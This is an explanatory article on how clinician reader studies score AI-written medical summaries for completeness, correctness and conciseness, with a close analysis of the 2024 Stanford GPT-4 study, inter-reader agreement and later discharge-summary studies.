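# Clinician reader studies of AI-written medical summaries: design, scoring and agreement between readers

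## What is a clinician reader study, and what does it measure?

A clinician reader study is an experiment in which doctors, called readers, score texts written by a language model against the clinical documents they are based on. In studies of medical summaries, these documents are the source notes, such as a radiology report, a patient's message or a progress note from intensive care. Often the readers also score summaries written by other doctors, without knowing which are which. The scores measure the quality of the text. Measuring how patients fare when a hospital relies on such summaries requires a different kind of study.

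### Omissions, errors and padding

In a 2024 article in the medical journal JAMA, Goodman and colleagues described a chest X-ray report that mentioned chills and a nonproductive cough. A language model's summary of the report added "fever". EHRIntelligence noted in its account of the article that this one-word mistake could lead a clinician to diagnose pneumonia, which the report alone might not have done.

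An invented report, built around the same error, leaves room for the other things that can go wrong:

> Source note: Chills and nonproductive cough. Small left pleural effusion, no consolidation. New 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe; CT advised. Mild wear in the thoracic spine. Old healed rib fracture.

> Summary: Fever, chills and nonproductive cough. Small left pleural effusion, no consolidation. Mild wear in the thoracic spine. Old healed rib fracture.

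(A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung; consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia.)

A doctor comparing the two will probably object first to the missing nodule, which could be an early cancer. This is a fault of completeness, which is how much of the clinically important content of the source notes the summary keeps. "Fever" is a fault of correctness, which is how free the summary is of statements that the source notes contradict or do not support. The worn spine and the healed rib are reported accurately, but nobody treating a cough needs them, so they make the summary less concise. Conciseness is how free the summary is of unimportant or repeated content.

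*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which ten physicians compared a model's summaries with those of medical experts. The researchers treated completeness as a matter of recall and correctness as a matter of precision, two terms from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the important content that the summary keeps. If the doctor counts five items in the invented report as important (chills, cough, effusion, absence of consolidation, nodule), the summary keeps four of them, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. Precision is the share of the summary's content that the source supports. The summary makes seven statements and the source note supports six of them, so precision is 6/7, or about 0.86.

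The analogy is loose because a search engineer would also count the spine and the rib as failures of precision, since they are irrelevant, and would arrive at 4/7. Reader studies score irrelevant content separately, under conciseness. Van Veen and colleagues also asked their readers which summary "includes less false information", a question about the amount of false information rather than its share of the summary. A long summary and a short one with one error each would tie, although the long one has higher precision.

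Completeness and conciseness depend on what the reader thinks is important. Van Veen and colleagues point out that a gastroenterologist, a radiologist and an oncologist may want different summaries of the same cancer patient, so one may need a detail that another finds unnecessary. Checking correctness is mostly more mechanical, but it can also require clinical judgement. One of the patient questions in their study mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy", and the expert's summary turned this into "diabetic neuropathy", which is nerve damage caused by diabetes. A clinician has to judge whether that is a sensible interpretation or an unsupported claim.

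The same division is still in use. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), which covered summaries of research literature rather than patient notes, readers deducted points for missing concepts, misinterpreted or fabricated content, and unnecessary or repeated information.

### The grid of scores

Readers seldom count statements. They usually give each summary a rating, and the ratings go into a grid with summaries in rows and readers in columns. Here is an invented one for completeness, on a scale from 1 to 5:

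| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Summary B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Summary C | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Summary D | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The study is meant to measure the differences between rows. All three readers score summary A well above summary D. Reader 2 is strict and scores every summary exactly one point below Reader 1, which lowers the averages but doesn't change the ranking. Reader 3 rates summary C level with A, while the other two readers put it a point below A. We can't tell from the scores whether Reader 3 overlooked an omission or saw it and thought it unimportant.

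Every average, significance test and measure of agreement is calculated from a grid like this. A study of three qualities has three grids. If readers give comparative ratings, saying which of two summaries is better and by how much, each row is a pair of summaries. The study has a crossed design if every reader scores every summary, so that no cell is empty. At the other extreme, each summary would have a single reader, and a different one each time. Nobody could then tell whether a score of 2 came from a poor summary or a strict reader.

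### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if the same readers on another day, or other readers with similar training, would reproduce them. They are valid if they measure the quality named on the scoring form. A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the summaries rather than from the readers or chance.

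Reliable scores can be invalid. Suppose a summary omits a nodule mentioned near the end of a twelve-page record, and three tired readers all stop at page eight. They will all wrongly agree that the summary is complete. Unreliable scores, however, are unlikely to be valid, because a score that changes with the reader or the day cannot follow the quality of the summary very closely. A good study therefore needs agreement between readers, but that agreement does not prove that the study measured the right thing.

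Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, looked at the scoring schemes in clinical use and found that validity and agreement between readers were both poorly documented. Many publications don't explain how the researchers built the scheme in enough detail for others to judge its validity. Researchers also often devise a scheme for one project with one reader, so agreement between readers can't be measured.

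### Where the term comes from

Radiologists "read" films, and a reader study was originally one in which several of them interpreted the same cases. The practice of using several readers goes back to the discovery that they can disagree widely about the same films. In the 1940s, a team in the United States compared four X-ray techniques for finding tuberculosis by using all four on about 1,200 people at a Veterans Administration institution. Five specialists read every set of films independently. Yerushalmy (1947) reported in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* that, on the standard large film, one reader picked out 50 of 1,256 films as suggesting tuberculosis and another picked out 100.

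Individual readers were also inconsistent with themselves. One reader marked 59 cases as positive on the standard film, then missed between 24 and 30 percent of them on the other three kinds, which made those three look distinctly worse. But this reader also read the standard films twice, some months apart, and on the first reading missed 22 percent of the cases they called positive on the second. Most of the apparent weakness of the other techniques therefore came from the reader's inconsistency, and a comparison using only this reader would have led to the wrong conclusion about the equipment.

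*Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the episode, describes how the findings startled the profession and prompted similar investigations in several countries. Radiologists were no worse than other doctors, but they were easier to test because a film, unlike a physical examination, is a stable record that many people can read many times. A written summary is also a stable record that can be read this way.

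The method has since become routine in imaging. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, who rate 25 to 100 cases with the disease and a similar number without it. Researchers call this a multi-reader multi-case study. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the fully crossed form, in which every reader interprets every patient's images.

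The term "reader study" was used in imaging before it was applied to text. In an imaging study, the patient either has the disease or does not, and researchers measure how well readers find it, for example with and without the help of software. In a summary study, researchers use the readers' judgments to measure the summaries, and there is usually no biopsy or later diagnosis to check those judgments against. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* firmly distinguishes a reader study, in which clinicians give an objective interpretation for a specified clinical task, from a questionnaire about whether they "like" a product. Summary studies can resemble either, depending on the questions readers answer. "Which summary do you prefer?" is a questionnaire item. "Which summary contains less false information?" is closer to a reading task, provided the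 reader has the source notes open, because a second reader can check the answer against them.

The term "reader study" is still used for evaluations of AI-written notes. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) reports a "physician reader study" in which two internists and a family doctor judged notes by physicians and by two models on completeness, accuracy and readiness for real use. The readers did not know who or what had written each note.

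### Why text-overlap scores do not replace readers

Doctors' time is expensive, while a computer can score thousands of summaries in minutes. The most popular automatic score, ROUGE, measures how many words or word sequences a generated summary shares with a reference summary, often one that a doctor wrote. Croxford and colleagues describe a variant, ROUGE-L, as the fraction of words that belong to the longest sequence the two texts have in common. The words in that sequence must appear in the same order in both texts but need not be adjacent.

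In an invented example, the reference summary is "Small left pleural effusion, no consolidation". The summary "Small right pleural effusion, no consolidation" puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, but five of its six words match the reference, so it scores 0.83 for word overlap. "A little pleural fluid on the left, and lungs without consolidation" is correct, but only three of its eleven words match, so it scores 0.27. Newer scores try to compare meanings or medical concepts as well as strings of words, which should help with paraphrases.

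Van Veen and colleagues tested four automatic scores, two of each kind, against their readers' judgements and found correlations of only about 0.2. The automatic scores measured how similar the model's summary was to the expert's, while the readers said which of the two was better, so the researchers could only correlate similarity with the size of the readers' preference. Two summaries can differ a great deal and be equally good, so a weak correlation is partly to be expected.

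A more basic difficulty is that the reference summary can be wrong. In one case in the same study, the expert's summary of a progress note wrongly included a urinary tract infection. An overlap score based on that summary penalizes a model for leaving the infection out. Readers who check the source notes can catch the mistake, whether the expert or the model made it. This matters more as models catch up with the doctors who write the references, because a score based on similarity to the expert's summary can't show when a model's summary is better.

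Some researchers now have one language model grade the summaries of another, which avoids the worst problems of scoring by word matching. Human readers are still needed to check the model's grades. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarization studies, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) ask anyone who uses a model as judge to calibrate it against human judgement and publish how closely the two agree.

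### How researchers usually run these studies

Two scoping reviews, which map the literature on a subject without pooling its results, describe ordinary practice. For *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 1, 2019 and June 18, 2024, and included 30 studies that summarized clinical text from patient records. More than half dealt with radiology reports. Of the 30 studies, 24 used ROUGE, and 10 used only automatic scores.

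Twenty studies used human evaluation, mostly on a small scale. Of the 18 that gave a number, ten had people assess between 2 and 50 documents, and only two went above 100. Fourteen of the 20 lacked blinding, so the people scoring may have known which summaries came from a machine. Only four of the 20 reported how far the readers agreed. Ten had at least two people score each document, so six apparently had the data to calculate agreement but published no figure. The other ten either could not have calculated it or did not describe their set-up well enough to show that they could.

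*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) is a broader review, with 71 studies in which people judged a model's output in any area of health care. It covers studies from January 2016 to July 2025, with a final search on June 29, 2026. Most of them concern answers to medical questions or advice for patients, and clinical documentation appears only among the studies from 2025. The review is therefore better evidence about how people evaluate models in medicine generally than about how they evaluate summaries. Yang and colleagues also use "reliability" in the title to mean whether users can trust the model's output, not, as above, whether readers' scores are reproducible.

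Most panels had five or fewer members. Adding up the figures in the review's table gives 47 such studies out of 71, including 22 that relied on one or two people. Five-point scales were the most common rating format, with 24 studies by the same kind of addition, followed by scoring schemes that researchers had devised for their own studies, with 23. The most commonly reported limitation was the subjectivity of the people scoring.

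Neither review covers the newest work, and expectations have risen. Khoruzhaya and colleagues set a minimum of two independent experts for each review, and want researchers to describe their blinding and report agreement statistics. Some studies are already much larger than usual. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, used 100 randomly selected hospital stays and had 22 attending physicians evaluate the summaries blind, with two physicians scoring each summary. This spreads the work but leaves most combinations of physician and summary without a score.

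## How did the ten-physician study of 2024 work, and what did it find?

Van Veen and colleagues at Stanford University published the ten-physician study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2024, after posting a first version the previous September. Their model was OpenAI's GPT-4. The physicians favored the model's summary in 36 percent of their answers, the expert's in 19 percent, and neither in the other 45 percent. The researchers concluded in the article's title that adapted language models "can outperform medical experts". Bednarczyk and colleagues open their review by disputing this conclusion because of how the researchers designed and evaluated the experiment.

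### What the readers compared

The researchers used automatic scores to compare eight language models and chose the highest scorer, GPT-4, to write the summaries that readers would see. For each new text, a program found the most similar texts in a training set and added as many as would fit to GPT-4's prompt as examples, together with experts' summaries of them.

The physicians judged the model on three tasks. In the first, the model turned the findings of a radiology report into an "impression", the short conclusion that the ordering doctor reads. In the second, it condensed a patient's rambling question into one question of 15 words or fewer. In the third, it listed three to seven medical problems from an intensive care progress note.

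The study used expert summaries that already existed. The impressions came from radiology reports that attending physicians had written in the course of their work, and the problem lists came from a collection of intensive care notes. Three medical experts had condensed the patient questions for an earlier dataset, and two physicians had checked their summaries.

Most of the source texts were short. The radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the dataset, and the patient questions averaged 83. Only the progress notes were longer, at about 1,000. The researchers left a fourth task, summarizing conversations between doctors and patients, out of the reader study because they considered the transcripts, which averaged about 1,500 tokens, and the summaries, which averaged 211, too unwieldy for readers. The study is therefore weak evidence about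 how well AI can condense a long chart with dozens of notes, which is the job many hospitals most want done.

Five board-certified radiologists read the radiology summaries, and five board-certified hospitalists (doctors who specialize in treating inpatients) read the other two sets. For each task, every reader saw the same 100 randomly selected inputs, each with the model's summary and the expert's, so the design was crossed within each task but not across tasks. Readers answered three questions per pair of summaries, which came to 300 answers from each radiologist and 600 from each hospitalist, or 4,500 in all.

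The researchers did not tell readers whether a radiologist or the model had written each summary. They randomized the order and standardized capitalization, punctuation and line breaks so that formatting would not reveal the author. The wording sometimes could, because radiologists' impressions occasionally recommended further tests or compared a scan with an earlier one, and the model had no earlier scans to compare. The researchers told readers to disregard such phrases. This was fair to the model, but it denied radiologists credit for content that good impressions often include. A radiologist who reads "not significantly changed from prior" can also still guess that a colleague wrote it.

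A longer summary has more room to be complete, which could also have skewed the comparison, so the prompts set length limits, such as 15 words for a patient question. GPT-4's summaries averaged 47 tokens against the experts' 44 on radiology reports, 15 against 14 on patient questions, and 29 against 27 on progress notes. Van Veen and colleagues found no significant difference in length on any of the three tasks, so GPT-4's higher completeness scores were not simply the result of writing more.

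### Three questions, five possible answers

For each pair, the readers answered three questions:

- Completeness: "Which summary more completely captures important information?"
- Correctness: "Which summary includes less false information?"
- Conciseness: "Which summary contains less non-important information?"

The physicians could answer that summary A or summary B was slightly or significantly better, or choose "neither". They only compared summaries and didn't rate how good each one was on its own, so "neither" could mean that both were excellent or that both were very poor.

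The researchers then converted the answers into scores from −10 to 10, with positive scores favoring the model and negative ones favoring the expert. They do not state the values in between, but equal steps would give −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. This fits a published example in which the model did badly on a progress note. The readers' average scores were −5 for completeness, −7 for correctness and −3 for conciseness, and the average of five scores in steps of five is always a whole number.

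Suppose one reader finds the model's summary significantly better than the expert's, one finds it slightly better, two answer "neither" and one slightly prefers the expert's. Their scores are 10, 5, 0, 0 and −5, which average 2. That is close to the model's overall result on completeness, the quality on which it did best.

### "Equivalent" in 45 percent of cases

The abstract of the journal article reports that readers considered the model's summaries "equivalent" to the experts' in 45 percent of cases and "superior" in 36 percent. A "case" here is one reader's answer to one question about one pair of summaries. The model's summaries were therefore equivalent or superior in 81 percent of cases, and the experts' were equivalent or superior in 64 percent, because the "equivalent" answers count toward both totals.

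In their October 2023 preprint, Van Veen and colleagues describe the 45 percent as cases in which GPT-4 was "non-inferior", a term with a stricter meaning in medical research. To show that a new treatment is non-inferior to an old one, researchers decide before the trial how much worse it could be and still be acceptable, an amount called the margin. They then estimate the difference between the treatments, with a confidence interval, and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. In this study, the researchers could have decided in advance that an average of −1 was the worst acceptable result, and then checked whether the whole interval stayed above −1.

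They set no such margin. The averages were mostly in the model's favor, so it might well have passed a reasonable test, but counting neutral answers can't replace that test. A reader may choose "neither" because the summaries are equally good, both are bad, the difference is too small to bother with, or the reader is tired and still has 60 pairs to judge.

Later accounts have described the result even more loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI can outperform humans writing medical summaries*, a news item from the university's own AI institute, reported that physicians preferred the AI summaries "more often than not". They preferred them in 36 percent of their answers, so the phrase is right only if neutral answers are excluded, which raises the share to about 65 percent. In October 2026, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a paper about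 summaries of advice on knee rehabilitation, still cited the study as showing that blinded physicians "frequently preferred" GPT-4's summaries, which is accurate if "frequently" can mean about a third of the time.

### The scores, reader by reader

Van Veen and colleagues published each reader's average score, which few studies do. The number after each ± is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores varied around the average. An asterisk marks a pooled score that was significantly above zero (p < 0.001).

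| Task | Reader | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 1 | 3.5 ± 5.6 | 1.7 ± 3.6 | 1.2 ± 4.8 |
| | 2 | 3.6 ± 6.6 | 2.5 ± 4.7 | −0.3 ± 5.4 |
| | 3 | 0.8 ± 2.9 | 0.6 ± 3.2 | −1.7 ± 3.0 |
| | 4 | 4.7 ± 4.7 | 2.9 ± 3.9 | 1.2 ± 3.8 |
| | 5 | 1.4 ± 4.0 | 0.6 ± 2.2 | −0.6 ± 3.4 |
| | Pooled | 2.8 ± 5.1* | 1.7 ± 3.7* | 0.0 ± 4.3 |
| | ICC | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
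| Patient questions | 1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 0.6 ± 3.4 | 0.3 ± 3.4 |
| | 2 | 1.0 ± 5.6 | −0.1 ± 3.6 | 0.1 ± 3.6 |
| | 3 | 2.3 ± 7.2 | 2.0 ± 5.3 | 2.2 ± 5.9 |
| | 4 | 1.9 ± 6.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| | 5 | 0.9 ± 5.7 | 0.4 ± 3.6 | 0.4 ± 3.6 |
| | Pooled | 1.6 ± 6.5* | 0.6 ± 3.7* | 0.6 ± 3.9* |
| | ICC | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Progress notes | 1 | 3.4 ± 7.5 | 0.5 ± 2.5 | 0.1 ± 4.5 |
| | 2 | 2.3 ± 6.5 | 0.6 ± 4.4 | 0.4 ± 4.2 |
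| | 3 | 2.7 ± 6.3 | 1.0 ± 4.4 | 0.9 ± 3.7 |
| | 4 | 2.5 ± 7.2 | 0.5 ± 6.8 | 1.7 ± 6.9 |
| | 5 | 2.0 ± 6.8 | −0.8 ± 4.5 | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| | Pooled | 2.6 ± 6.9* | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.6 ± 4.5* |
| | ICC | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Overall | Pooled | 2.3 ± 5.8* | 0.8 ± 3.7* | 0.4 ± 4.0* |
| | ICC | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The result for completeness is the most solid, because all fifteen averages in that column are positive. However, the overall score of 2.3 is less than halfway from "neither" to "slightly better". The overall scores for correctness and conciseness are much smaller, at 0.8 and 0.4.

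These results are still statistically significant because there were so many answers. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the answers by how far they are from neutral and checks whether those favoring the model outweigh those favoring the expert. The test usually leaves out neutral answers. It was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage to the model. On the individual tasks, GPT-4 had a significant advantage in seven of nine comparisons, all except conciseness on radiology reports and correctness on progress notes. Whether the readers' answers should be pooled this way is a separate question.

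The oddest scores for the patient questions came from Reader 4, a hospitalist who averaged 0.0 on both correctness and conciseness with no variation, which means answering "neither" on both qualities for all 100 pairs. This may have been a considered view, since a 15-word summary has little room for false or superfluous content. But Reader 3 averaged 2.0 and 2.2 on the same pairs, so the two readers at least differed on what was worth marking.

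The hospitalist's 200 neutral answers also count towards the "equivalent" cases and make up about a tenth of them, calculated from the published percentages. Reader 5 of the progress notes gave almost equally uniform scores for conciseness. If the scores went in steps of five, that reader's standard deviation of 1.2 means that at most six answers were something other than "neither".

The ICCs, which measure agreement between the readers, range from 0.21 for conciseness on patient questions to 0.77 for completeness on progress notes. A high ICC does not mean that the model did well. The second highest, 0.74, is for correctness on progress notes, where the model's average score was only 0.4. The readers largely agreed about which pairs favored the model and which favored the expert, but those scores nearly cancelled out in the average.

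In the October preprint, Van Veen and colleagues call these figures "intra-reader" correlations. That term normally refers to a reader's agreement with their own earlier scores, but the researchers calculated agreement between different readers, which is usually called "inter-reader" agreement. The figures are for the average of the five readers' scores, so the reliability of a single reader would be lower.

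### Errors and possible harm

The averages are little guide to the kinds of mistakes made. In one radiology report, the expert confused left and right, but GPT-4 did not. In one progress note, GPT-4 listed low blood pressure, anemia and chronic lung disease, which the expert had missed, but left out the patient's history of high blood pressure. In another progress note, the one with average scores of −5, −7 and −3, GPT-4 invented several conditions, including eosinophilia, an excess of one type of white blood cell.

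Van Veen and colleagues sorted fabricated information into three types and counted how often each occurred. GPT-4 misinterpreted something ambiguous in 6 percent of samples, changed a fact so that it became wrong in 2 percent, and invented something with no basis in the source in 5 percent. The figures for the experts were 9, 4 and 12 percent. Some of what the experts seemed to invent may have been things they knew from elsewhere. A doctor who has looked after a patient for a week, or who can open last month's scan, may include something true that is not in the text given to the model. A reader with only that text can't tell this from a fabrication.

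One of these cases is the urinary tract infection that an expert wrongly added to a problem list. The reader noticed the error but assumed that the model had made it. The October preprint quotes the reader's comment as "[the human] is hallucinating". Square brackets normally mark an editor's insertion, so the reader presumably wrote something else there. The wrong guess did not distort the score, because the summary was anonymous and the reader marked it down for a real error. If the summaries had been labelled, a reader who expected the model to make things up might have checked the expert's list less carefully.

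The researchers also tried to estimate how such errors could harm patients. They took radiology and progress note pairs whose summaries differed in completeness or correctness, and asked physicians, still blinded, how likely and how serious harm would be if a clinic used the worse summary. The experts' summaries did slightly worse, with 14 percent for likelihood and 22 percent for extent, against 12 and 16 percent for GPT-4's. These figures are estimates for a hypothetical clinic, and they come from pairs selected because one summary was worse, so they are not rates of harm for summaries in general. Still, of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, this was the only one to assess the risk to patients.

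The study's reliance on automatic scores is a weakness. The researchers used them to choose GPT-4, but the scores turned out to correlate only weakly with the readers' preferences, and the readers never saw the other seven models' summaries. GPT-4 was far enough ahead of the open models that it was probably still a reasonable choice. The researchers also found that the four scores reflected different qualities. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, correlated most with completeness and least with conciseness. BERTScore, which compares meanings, and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, correlated most with correctness.

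### What changed between versions

The September 2023 preprint had six readers (three radiologists and three hospitalists), and the next version, in October, had ten. Comparing the two gives the impression that the model's advantage shrank when more doctors joined. On progress notes, for example, the pooled score for completeness was 5.4 in the first preprint and is 2.6 in the table above.

The explanation is almost certainly a change of scale. The first preprint also gives its range as −10 to 10, but it lists standard deviations as high as 15.1, and scores within that range can't have a standard deviation much above 10. Halving all its numbers reproduces eight of the nine rows for individual readers in the later table, apart from rounding, and comes close to the ninth, so the first scores evidently ran from −20 to 20. On the later scale, the pooled completeness score for progress notes fell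 only from 2.7 to 2.6, and the radiology score rose from about 2.0 to 2.8.

The final version also drops a claim made in both 2023 preprints, that on radiology reports there were "zero instances" in which the human beat GPT-4 on correctness. The table contradicts that claim. Radiologist 3's correctness scores averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If none of those scores had been negative, the standard deviation could have been at most about 2.4. Radiologist 3 must therefore have preferred the expert's summary at least once, and the same calculation shows that Radiologist 2 did too.

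### The design since then

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the study's design. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, adapted the Stanford study's definitions of completeness, correctness and conciseness. They compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model built into the hospital's record system, wrote the other. As in the Stanford study, the readers were blinded and the order within each pair was random.

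Readers gave each summary an absolute rating from 1 to 5 on each quality, and two of the eight readers scored each pair. The researchers decided beforehand to treat total scores less than 2 points apart, on a scale from 3 to 15, as equivalent. That is closer to a proper margin than counting neutral answers, although their main test was still only for a difference, and they found none. Both versions had a median total of 14, because the model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences offset each other. When Mehri and colleagues asked whether readers would trust each summary in routine care, both readers trusted the physician's version in 279 cases and the model's in 249.

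Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, also used blinded pairs, for the one-sentence summaries that emergency doctors write about their patients. Their readers judged summaries of 99 visits for accuracy, completeness and clinical utility, and gave an overall preference. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) scores the same three qualities as the Stanford study but relies on one clinician rather than a panel.

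Results have varied more between studies than methods have, especially on conciseness, where GPT-4 had a small advantage in the 2024 study. In a 2025 study of simulated primary care records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information 91.9 percent of the time when a clinician had written it and 40.5 percent when an AI had. The AI summaries did better at including everything important. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, the experts' summaries of research papers had the highest average scores for correctness and completeness, and scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on those two qualities and on conciseness. Those experts wrote their summaries for the study, while the radiologists whose impressions were compared with GPT-4's had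 written them during routine work.

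## How should completeness, correctness and conciseness be scored?

Van Veen and colleagues had readers say which of two summaries was better, while Mehri and colleagues had them rate each summary from 1 to 5. Other researchers ask readers to list the mistakes in a summary. A comparative rating shows which summary is better, an absolute rating shows whether a summary is good enough, and an error count shows which mistakes occur and how often. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same summaries.

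### One pair of summaries, scored three ways

Here is an invented hospital note, with two summaries of it for the patient's family doctor:

> Source note: Admitted with chest pain, heart attack ruled out. New atrial fibrillation, started apixaban. Creatinine up to 1.9, repeat in one week. Stop ibuprofen. Slept well.

> Summary A: Chest pain, heart attack ruled out. New atrial fibrillation, started apixaban. Creatinine up to 1.9, repeat in one week. Continue ibuprofen.

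> Summary B: Chest pain. New atrial fibrillation. Continue ibuprofen. Slept well.

(Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm. Apixaban prevents the clots it can cause, but makes bleeding more likely. A rising creatinine level is a sign that the kidneys are struggling.)

One reader might score them like this:

| | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative rating | A significantly better (+10) | Neither (0) | A slightly better (+5) |
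| Absolute rating of A | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Absolute rating of B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors in A | None | 1 major | None |
| Errors in B | 4 omissions | 1 major | 1 unneeded statement |

Summary A easily wins the comparison, but a family doctor who follows it will keep a patient with failing kidneys on ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys further and, together with apixaban, cause serious bleeding. Summary B contains the same mistake, so the comparative rating for correctness is zero, the same as if neither summary had any errors.

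The absolute rating of 2 for correctness reveals the problem, but averaging it with the two fives hides it by giving Summary A 4 out of 5. Of the three methods, only the error count shows a developer what to fix, but it also takes the most work and needs the most rules. For example, "continue ibuprofen" could count as one error or as two, since the summary also omits the instruction to stop.

### Comparative ratings

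Absolute ratings depend partly on how strict the reader is. Having the same reader compare two summaries largely removes this problem, because a strict reader is strict about both. Comparisons can also pick up small differences between two good summaries that would both get a 5 on an absolute scale.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, used almost the same scale as the ten-physician study. It compared physicians' accounts of 100 general medicine admissions with accounts drafted by OpenAI models inside the record system. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) first edited both versions without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. On average, they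 changed 31.5 percent of the models' text and 44.8 percent of the physicians'.

Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, with two of them judging each pair. As in the ten-physician study, scores ran from −10 to 10, and positive ones favored the model's version. These were the averages:

| Quality | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.00 | <0.001 |
| Concise | −1.02 | 0.20 |
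| Cohesive (easy to follow) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Confabulation-free (nothing invented or wrong) | −0.98 | 0.002 |
| Sum of all four | 1.70 | 0.46 |

The edited model drafts were more complete and less accurate. The sum of the scores doesn't differ significantly from zero, and Small and colleagues describe the versions as equal in overall quality. But the sum hides the gain in completeness and the loss of accuracy, and a hospital would want to know about both.

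The −0.98 is an average and matches no individual rating, because the smallest preference a reader could express was worth 5 points. Readers saw no difference in 129 of 200 evaluations. They found the physician's version slightly freer of errors in 43 and significantly freer in 9, and favored the model's version in the other 19. The nine evaluations with a significant difference matter most for safety, but they can't be identified from the average. The hospitalists attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, but the researchers did not assess how much harm any of the errors could do.

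The two hospitalists who judged each pair gave the same answer only 26 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the quality being judged, and came within one step of each other 63 to 88 percent of the time. The 47 percent was for errors, where most answers were "even". Based on the published counts, two people answering at random in the same proportions would also match about 47 percent of the time, so the hospitalists seem to have agreed on which summaries contained more errors no more often than they would by chance. The average for the whole group may still be informative even though the verdict on any one pair is not.

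The results of a comparison depend heavily on which rival model the researchers choose. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors gave blind preferences between GPT-4o and models made by John Snow Labs, a company that employs several of the researchers. The doctors preferred the company's small model 45 to 92 percent more often on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. Those figures would help someone choose between the two models, but they don't show whether either is safe, since a model can win most comparisons against a poor rival.

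### Why completeness and conciseness pull against each other

A summary can be perfectly complete if it copies the entire record, or perfectly concise if it is very short. Completeness and conciseness don't always conflict, since replacing "slept well" with "started apixaban" would improve Summary B on both. They conflict over facts that might or might not matter, such as a normal test result or an old operation. Some readers will call the summary padded if it includes these facts, and others will call it incomplete if it leaves them out.

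Longer summaries often score higher for completeness and lower for conciseness. In the New York study, the edited model drafts averaged 237 words against 207 for the physicians' versions, and readers found them more complete and perhaps less concise. In the Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues, the model's summaries were shorter, at 124 words against the physicians' 204, and were less complete and more concise. Neither study shows that language models are naturally thorough or terse, because people chose the prompts, and the New York software also had a setting for preferred length.

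Length also affects correctness, because each additional statement could be wrong. Scoring only correctness therefore favors summaries that leave things out, so researchers should always publish word counts with the scores.

Adding the scores together hides the conflict between the qualities. The totals in the Dutch study were equal, but 20 of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Of these, ten lacked the clinical course and nine the management plan. A family doctor can skip an unnecessary sentence but can't guess a missing plan. With equal weights, a point lost for padding counts as much as a point lost for an omission, and few clinicians would agree with that if asked directly.

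### Absolute ratings need written anchors

One reader may give 3 out of 5 to an average summary, while another may give it to one that is barely acceptable. Researchers can reduce this inconsistency with anchors, which are written descriptions of what each score requires.

The most detailed set for AI-written summaries is probably the one in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed the instrument, called PDSQI-9, with several partners, including Epic, which makes the record software used in New York and the Dutch hospital. They started from the PDQI-9, an older form for grading clinicians' notes, which had no items for typical faults of language models such as invented facts.

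Nine people revised the form in three rounds: three physicians who specialize in medical informatics, two software developers, two data scientists, a quality improvement specialist and a computational linguist. They used a "semi-Delphi" process, a variant of a standard method for getting experts to agree. In the first round, they reviewed the literature and decided what to measure. They dropped two items from the old form, "up-to-date" and "consistent", because other items covered them, and added items on citations and stigmatizing language. In the second round, they wrote definitions and scoring instructions. In the third, three senior physicians tried the form out, and the panel kept revising it until all three agreed on the wording.

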